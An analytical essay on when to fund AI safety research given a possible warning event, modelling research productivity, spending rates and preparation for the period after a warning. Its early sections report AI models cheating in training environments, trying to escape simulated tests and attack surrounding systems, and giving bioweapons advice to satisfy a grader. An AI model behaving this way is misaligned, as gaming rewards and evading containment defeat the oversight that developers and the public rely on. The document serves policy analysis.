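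In work on training environments, as in AI-written alignment research, more automated output was of limited use without good checking. Training environments are simulated tasks on which a model practises, and some of them reward it for cheating. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month, rebuilt the system and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Automated monitors could flag suspicious environments quickly, but people had to decide whether each flag was correct, and they sometimes dismissed a real problem as a false alarm.

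### What the first results show

One of Anthropic's experiments is a small example of earlier work making later research easier. Researchers trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible, to find out whether cheating in training could lead to the kind of behaviour seen in the summer. They could choose from environments that earlier monitoring and quality reviews had already identified. They also designed simulations using details of the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI had shared.

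The resulting model tried to escape from simulated tests and attack simulated computers to score well. It was also willing to give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave as much. This is fairly good evidence that cheating in training can produce dangerous behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't think such cheating was the only cause of the incidents.

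Without those 80 environments, researchers could have made their own, but that would have taken time, and artificial examples might have been less convincing. The incidents also gave researchers parts of a real case to reproduce. Before July, they had to imagine how an AI agent might break out of a test.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published in early September, describes a test based on the Hugging Face attack. In the test, a model faces very difficult tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried. In separate tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

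These are the company's own tests, and one of them closely resembles an accident it already knew about. A model could pass that test and still behave badly in a situation nobody had tested. The figures also don't show how much researchers achieved in the weeks after July. OpenAI describes Astra's behaviour as the culmination of several long-running lines of alignment research. If that is right, much of the improvement came from work that started before the warning, as we would expect if the stock exponent is positive.

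Some of the new protection will keep costing money. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the company doubled that work, it would need about twice as much monitoring. Extra money is very useful here because the method already exists and the remaining cost is mostly chips. But buying more chips extends the monitoring to more work without producing new knowledge, so a method that misses a certain kind of deception will still miss it.

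It is too soon to measure how much research the 2026 incidents prompted. Both companies reported pauses, new safeguards and a few experiments within about two months, but important alignment ideas could take years to develop or recognize. The companies also had an interest in showing that they had responded well. An independent comparison of what safety researchers achieved in the year before July 2026 and the year after would be much more informative.

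### Which claims the cases support

Cook and Corlouer combine the claim that late research depends on a few people with the claim that it is serial, so the table separates the two.

| Claim about the late phase | COVID-19 | Anthrax letters | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money adds little | Mostly against it for vaccines; treatment trials show waste more than a weak response to money | Unclear, because funding and rules changed together | Unclear; money can buy monitoring, but not access |
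| Only a few skilled people can do the work | Partly for it in vaccine design, against it in testing | Against it, because many new authors joined | Partly for it, because insiders did most of the work, but in large numbers |
| The work is serial | Partly for it, because design had to come before testing | Partly for it, because clearance had to come before laboratory work | Little evidence yet |
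| Earlier research makes new research easier | Strongly for it | Little direct evidence | Some support, mostly from the companies' own accounts |

These verdicts could change if we looked at other emergencies. All three cases are famous, and the COVID-19 vaccines are famous partly because they worked so well. Warnings are much easier to forget when researchers found nothing useful or nobody funded the work, so relying on famous cases can make research after a warning look more successful than it usually is.

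A fairer study would start with a list of warnings, chosen without knowing what research followed. It would also need similar fields that received no warning, to show what researchers would have achieved anyway. The *Klebsiella* figures come closest to this here, but two changes happened at once, and the figures don't show the separate effect of each.

The cases also differ from the late phase in how much a late solution is worth. A COVID-19 vaccine was still very valuable a year into the pandemic, because most of the people it could help were still alive. If an unsafe AGI caused a permanent disaster, a solution that arrived a year later would be worthless. The success against the coronavirus is therefore better evidence that people can do a lot of research after a warning than that they can finish it in time.

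## When to spend, given a possible warning

A funder deciding when to pay for research might reason as follows:

- Money held back for the late phase will buy little extra research.
- Research done before the warning makes late research more productive.
- So money for research should go out before the warning.

The conclusion may well be right, but the productivity of late research has surprisingly little to do with it.

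### How much to hold back

If extra money adds little in the late phase, a large reserve is wasteful, but a small one can still buy most of the late research. A funder who believed this should still hold back a few million dollars.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder can spend only 10% of its capital after the warning, so an extra dollar saved adds ten cents to late spending. The model gives no value to money left over when AGI arrives, so the other 90 cents are then worthless to the funder.

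The funder could also spend late money on influence. Cook and Corlouer choose an exponent of 0.1 for this, so doubling the money adds about 7%. They expect influence to come more easily to those who already have some, because people who panic will look for trustworthy organizations to follow. An organization would have to earn that trust before the warning.

Money spent before the warning buys more research if it is spread over several years. At Cook and Corlouer's ordinary η of 0.3, $100 million spent in one year buys 4 units of research, while $10 million a year for ten years buys 20. The first few million dollars spent each year produce the most research per dollar, and a funder who waits for a warning misses that research every year.

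### What an early unit is worth at the end

Suppose a field has one more unit of research when the warning comes. To find out how much more it will have when AGI arrives, we can differentiate the late-phase solution from the two-phase model with respect to the starting stock:

dR_end/dR0 = (R_end / R0)^α

In the worked example, the stock grows from 26 units to 27.81 and α is 0.3, so the extra unit adds 1.07^0.3, or about 1.02, units to the final stock. One unit is the early research itself, and the other 0.02 is the extra late research it makes possible.

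That 2% is a weak reason to start early. If old research loses 3% of its value a year, as Cook and Corlouer assume for ordinary times, a unit loses 2% in eight months, enough to cancel the bonus. The bonus would be 7% if the same money were available over a two-year late phase, and 23% if the field doubled its stock after the warning, which would probably take a lot of help from AI. The calculation leaves out chains of dependent steps, where one early step can determine whether the work finishes in time.

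Early research is valuable in this model mainly because its findings last, so there would be almost as much reason to start early in a field where old findings didn't help new research at all (α = 0).

### Why the order of spending can cancel out

The bonus looks much larger over decades. If α is 0.5 and the stock quadruples before AGI, a unit produced at the beginning is worth two units at the end. So it seems a funder should spend early to give later researchers more to build on.

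But money spent later also has an advantage, because it pays researchers who already have a larger stock to build on. If α stays constant and no research goes out of date, the two advantages cancel exactly. To see this, we can replace the stock R with another measure, Z:

Z = R^(1−α) / (1−α)

By the chain rule, dZ/dt = R^(−α) · dR/dt. The growth equation says that dR/dt = x^η · R^α, so the stock terms cancel:

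dZ/dt = x^η

Each year's spending therefore adds the same amount to Z whenever it happens. (This works for any α except 1, where the logarithm of R does the same job.)

For example, suppose α is 0.5, η is 0.3 and a field starts with 25 units of research, which makes Z equal to 10. The funder will spend $1 million in one year and $39 million in another, adding 1 and 3 to Z:

| Order of spending | Stock at the start | After one year | After two years |
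|---|---|---|---|
| $1m, then $39m | 25 | 30.25 | 49 |
| $39m, then $1m | 25 | 42.25 | 49 |

If AGI arrives after two years, the order of spending makes no difference. If it might arrive after one, it is better to spend the larger sum first, but that would also be true if α were 0.

If the date of AGI is known and savings earn a return of r a year, the funder gets the most research by increasing spending at a rate of r/(1−η) a year, because moving a dollar from one year to another would then produce no more research. With a return of 8.5% and an η of 0.3, spending should grow by about 12% a year. This rate doesn't depend on the stock exponent α.

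When the date is uncertain, α can affect timing only through the curve that relates research to the chance of success. The same Z gives a different stock of research at each α, and therefore a different chance of success.

Research that goes out of date adds a second effect. If R loses 3% a year, Z loses 3% times (1−α). The best growth rate of spending for a known date is then about 14% if α is 0.5, 16% if it is 0 and 19% if it is −0.5. A positive α therefore moves some spending earlier, because old research holds its value better in terms of Z, and a negative α moves some later.

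The cancellation also requires the same α throughout, whereas Cook and Corlouer raise it from 0 to 0.3 at the warning.

### How fast Cook and Corlouer would spend

Cook and Corlouer calculated the best spending schedule for several dates of AGI and several levels of difficulty. The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030, on research and influence together:

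| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median date of AGI: 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Other passages in the article give slightly different figures for the hard cases. Research and influence each get roughly half of the spending. Cook and Corlouer thought the community was spending at most 3% a year, so even the lowest rate in the table would have been an increase. They found that the best schedule usually does 5 to 15% better than spending only the returns on the capital.

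If the funder spent 35% of its $4 billion a year, about $700 million a year would go to research, compared with the $45 million the field spent in 2022. Because η is 0.3, this would yield only about 2.3 times as much research per year. The spending rates are high because of the risk that money will still be unspent when AGI arrives.

These figures leave out spending after a warning, so they support spending faster than in 2022 but don't show how to divide money between the early and late phases.

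Cook added a follow-up with uncertain inputs to Cook and Corlouer's article. It found that the best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6% of capital a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. Cook warned that these results came from few random samples. He also assumed that money has the same returns after a warning as before it, so the 4 to 6% doesn't reflect the view that money spent late achieves little.

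### Why opposite exponents gave the same advice

Cook and Corlouer's result that a funder should spend faster at an α of −0.5 or 0.5 than at 0 is unexplained. The substitution rules out the explanation that the funder should hurry because later research builds on earlier research, since that effect cancels out. Research going out of date can't explain the result either, because at −0.5 it favours spending later.

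Part of the explanation may be that changing α also changes how productive research is from the first day. With a stock of 26 units, R^α is about 5 when α is 0.5 and about 0.2 when α is −0.5, so the same budget initially produces 26 times as much research in the first case as in the second. A fairer comparison would divide the stock by 26 before raising it to the power α, so that all three fields start out equally productive.

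The next table shows what happens after an effort that would double the stock at an α of 0. This effort equals about eight years of research at the 2022 budget, ignoring losses. The chance of success starts at 10%, and influence stays the same.

| Stock exponent (α) | Stock, original equation | Chance of success | Stock, equal starting output | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 328 | almost 100% | 59 | 43% |
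| 0 | 52 | 35% | 52 | 35% |
| −0.5 | 31 | 13% | 48 | 30% |

In the original equation, an α of 0.5 makes the problem easy. The funder can reach near-certain success within a few years, after which more research adds almost nothing. So it should spend early, in case AGI arrives before then.

The result for −0.5 is harder to explain. Suppose AGI could arrive in 2030 or 2040. Money spent now helps in both cases, while money spent in the 2030s helps only if AGI arrives in 2040. If the stock doubles by then, a year of work will yield only 71% as much research as it does now. Both effects favour spending now. But the funder is still near the bottom of the S-shaped curve, where each unit of preparedness adds more than the one before, and this favours building up to a large effort later.

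If research yields very little, the funder may prefer to buy influence, which Cook and Corlouer expect to become more expensive as competition grows. That would be a reason to spend early, though not on research. In their results, the funder spends more slowly on a harder problem when the median date is 2040, which counts against the simpler explanation that people should always hurry when a problem is hard.

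Someone could test these explanations by rerunning the model with a reference stock and with influence held fixed. Until then, a funder shouldn't conclude from the result that research needs faster spending if it gets harder over time.

### Where the gain from a warning comes from

Cook and Corlouer report gains of 36% for a six-month warning and 56% for a one-year warning. The yearly rate of late spending is the same in both cases, so the longer warning brings twice the time and twice the money.

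The worked example can separate the two. Suppose the funder divides the $400 million equally between research and influence, and competition doesn't make influence more expensive. Starting from a 10% chance of success, the result is:

| Late phase | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| $400m over half a year | 13.0% |
| $4,000m over half a year | 13.7% |
| $400m over one year | 16.4% |

In this model, doubling the time raises the chance of success far more than spending ten times the money does, so the gain from a warning comes mostly from time.

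This result also seems to come from extra time that a real warning wouldn't provide. In the published equations, the warning comes on the date when AGI would otherwise have arrived, and the late phase follows, so the funder gets an extra half-year to work. With a real warning, people would usually learn that they had six months left, which they would have had anyway.

If AGI's date is fixed, we should compare the late phase with an ordinary half-year. A funder that was already spending 12% of its capital a year, half of it on research, would add about 2.2 units to the stock in an ordinary half-year and 1.8 in the late phase. These figures imply that the warning would reduce research, which can't be right because the funder could ignore the warning. The comparison is also subject to Trammell's problem with the unit of money. But it shows that faster research can't be what makes the warning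 so valuable in this model.

A real warning could still come with extra time. If a laboratory is holding back a finished AGI, that time comes from its restraint, and the warning only makes the funder aware of it. Persuading the laboratory to wait another six months could then be worth much more than a larger reserve.

Cook and Corlouer were somewhat surprised that the prospect of a warning increased early spending. The S-shaped curve may explain why. If late work will raise the chance of success from 10% to 13%, the funder will reach a steeper part of the curve, where an extra unit of preparedness adds about a quarter more to that chance than it would at 10%. This makes early research more valuable, even if it doesn't speed up late research.

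### Reasons to wait

In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord argued for waiting mainly because we are "nearsighted with respect to time". Someone who spends ten years on a distant risk may find out that another risk was more serious, that a different approach was better, or that other people would have done the work anyway. Later researchers may also have tools that make the same work easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later.

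Whether that is a good enough reason to wait depends on how much late money can do. Suppose a funder can add $1 million either to a year in which the field spends $45 million on research or to a late phase in which it spends at a rate of $400 million a year. The early money buys more research, because fewer people are already at work. We can then ask what share of the early research has to remain useful for the two options to be equally good:

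share = (k · η / 0.3) · (45 / 400)^0.7

Here η is the late spending exponent, and k is how productive the late phase is compared with ordinary times at $400 million a year.

| Late phase | Share of early research that must stay useful |
|---|---|
| η = 0.05, k = 1 | 4% |
| η = 0.05, k = 3 | 11% |
| η = 0.3, k = 1 | 22% |
| η = 0.3, k = 3 | 65% |

If only a tenth of early research turns out to be useful, the funder should still spend early in the top row and wait in the last two, while the second row is close to a tie. So someone who accepts Ord's pessimistic figure has reason to spend early only if they also believe that late money achieves very little.

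These shares don't include the return on savings. Five years at 8.5% would multiply each share by 1.5. But if only ten cents of each saved dollar can be used in the late phase, each share falls to a tenth of its value. The funder also has to allow for the chance that no warning comes.

Research can go out of date even if it was about the right problem. At a loss of 3% a year, 74% of it remains after ten years. At 20% a year, the pessimistic end of Cook and Corlouer's range, only 14% remains, which would be enough in the top two rows but not in the others. However, outdated research may have attracted people who are still useful, which Cook and Corlouer mention as a way for it to make later work cheaper.

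Ord recommends spending some of the money early, on things that stay useful when plans change: working out which problems matter, gaining skills and bringing more people into the field. He suggests that an hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. He also supports early research if it shows whether a danger is real or helps a field gain academic respect.

In 2014 he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. A funder who thinks AGI is five years away has much less to gain from waiting for a clearer view, and recruits have less time to become useful.

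Cook and Corlouer built a second model that fits Ord's advice fairly well. In it, a community can build up its capacity, such as skills, people and trust, or use that capacity for work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. Spending early mostly means training people and earning trust. With a median date of 2040 or 2050, the community should use up at most about 3% of its capacity a year in the near future, and with a median of 2030, 5 to 10%.

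### Progress once the system exists

Safety research may also go much faster once there is an AGI to study. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls this a "safety windfall". Before then, researchers have to work with weaker systems and guess how an AGI will be built. Afterwards, they can examine the real system in a restricted environment, look for ways it might fail and use its abilities to help with research.

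The paper is about when to deploy such a system, not when to spend money. It considers only the interests of people alive today, many of whom would die of ordinary causes during a long delay. In its model, the progress that follows the arrival of AGI has four stages:

| Stage | Length | Rate of safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | weeks to months | very fast |
| 2b | about a year | fast |
| 2c | several years | about the same as before AGI |
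| 2d | no limit | very slow |

Progress slows because researchers solve the easiest problems first. In many of the cases Bostrom considers, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it.

If this is right, the late phase could be very productive, but that is a claim about k, not η. Bostrom's model includes neither money nor researchers, and each year of safety work simply removes a certain fraction of the remaining risk. So the paper gives a reason to want more time after AGI exists, but no reason to think that a funder's savings would achieve much then. Bostrom also assumes the windfall, giving plausible reasons for it but no measurements.

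The model also leaves out the possibility that earlier research makes late progress faster. This omission matters because a windfall that arrives regardless of what people did before is a reason to spend less on early research. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% when AGI is ready, and the first two stages each halve it, leaving 10%. If earlier research had already reduced the starting risk to 20%, the final risk would be 5%. The early research would have removed 5 percentage points of risk, compared with 20 without the windfall.

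The windfall of fast progress after a warning probably depends on work done beforehand. If the fastest progress lasts ten weeks, a researcher who needs three months to learn the subject will miss all of it. A team that already has good methods for looking inside AI models could start on the first day. The windfall is therefore a strong reason to do early work that helps people use those weeks well, but a weaker reason to fund research early that they could do much better after the warning.

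A laboratory may also have no time to pause. Bostrom thinks the leading company is only a few months ahead. If the lead is two months, the laboratory might get most of stage 2a and none of stage 2b before a competitor catches up.

### When several funders respond

When there are several funders, the best time for one to spend depends on when the others spend, so Trammell would treat the decision as a game.

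Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models funders who all want the same thing but differ in how patient they are. In the simplest cases, the patient funders spend nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later. Suppose two funders have $100 million each. The impatient one wants them to spend a combined $120 million early, and the patient one wants $60 million. The impatient funder spends all its $100 million early. That is already more than the patient funder wanted, so the patient funder saves everything for later.

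The impatient funder gains from moving first. It can spend all its money early because it knows that the patient funder will have money for the late phase. Acting alone, neither funder would have chosen the final split of $100 million early and $100 million late.

The advice to an individual donor therefore depends on what other funders are doing. If large funders are already saving for a warning, a small donor can spend everything beforehand without leaving the field unprepared. If everyone else is spending now, it may be worth keeping a reserve, unless the warning would bring in a lot of other money anyway.

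The forum post *we need unhobbled donors* applies similar reasoning to AI safety in 2026. It predicts that a lot of new money will reach the field, but slowly. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, has committed $25 billion without saying when it will spend it. The post urges individual donors to give early and to start projects that larger funders can expand later, since new people and organizations take time to become useful. Its author works on building the field and is arguing for more donations, but is less confident about how large the effects are.

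According to the post, good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision. If the late phase is short, a funder that worked at that speed and started accepting applications on the day of a warning would make some of its grants after AGI had arrived.

### Preparing for the late phase

A funder can shorten that delay by deciding in advance whom to pay. It could sign agreements that release money automatically if a particular event occurs, such as a laboratory announcing that it is withholding a system. The event has to be specific, or people will spend the first month arguing about whether it has happened.

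Cook and Corlouer give having a plan as one reason late spending might work well. They don't estimate its value, but their equation can be used for a rough estimate. If a field would otherwise lose the first three weeks of a 26-week late phase to confusion, avoiding that loss increases late research by about 13%. Ten times the money would add about as much at an η of 0.05.

People could rehearse the plan by spending a week each year on an invented warning. They would have to find out who is available, get everyone onto the right computers and choose the first experiments. A rehearsal might show, for example, that two projects were relying on the same expert. Rehearsing would still be useful if the next warning turned out to be false, because the same people could use what they had learned when another one came.

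Training matters most for people who would otherwise need months to learn the subject. A funder could pay some of them, such as engineers and scientists in other jobs, to practise AI safety work for a few weeks a year, much as armies train reservists. The funder would have to keep recruiting, since people change careers and forget what they have learned.

Access takes longer to arrange than money. Outsiders who want to study a laboratory's system would need background checks, contracts and perhaps a room they are allowed to work in. They could arrange this while the laboratory is still studying weaker systems. An agreement that nobody has used is risky, because the laboratory may find a reason to refuse access when the system is valuable and everyone is in a hurry.

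Writing up results may be the cheapest way to prepare. Suppose half of a field's 26 units of research exist only in private notes and in the memories of people who won't have access. The researchers inside the laboratory can then build on only 13 units, and their output falls by about a fifth. The larger loss is that nobody can apply the other 13 units to the finished system. Researchers could prevent much of this loss by spending a few months writing a clear account of what they tried, including what failed. If some results would be dangerous to publish, researchers could give them to the laboratories privately.

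Laboratories can also decide beforehand how they will respond to bad news. In the version of Bostrom's model that includes safety tests, the best policy is to deploy sooner when a system keeps passing and later when it keeps failing. The tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. A laboratory that has publicly promised to wait after certain failures will find it harder to explain them away when a competitor is two months behind.
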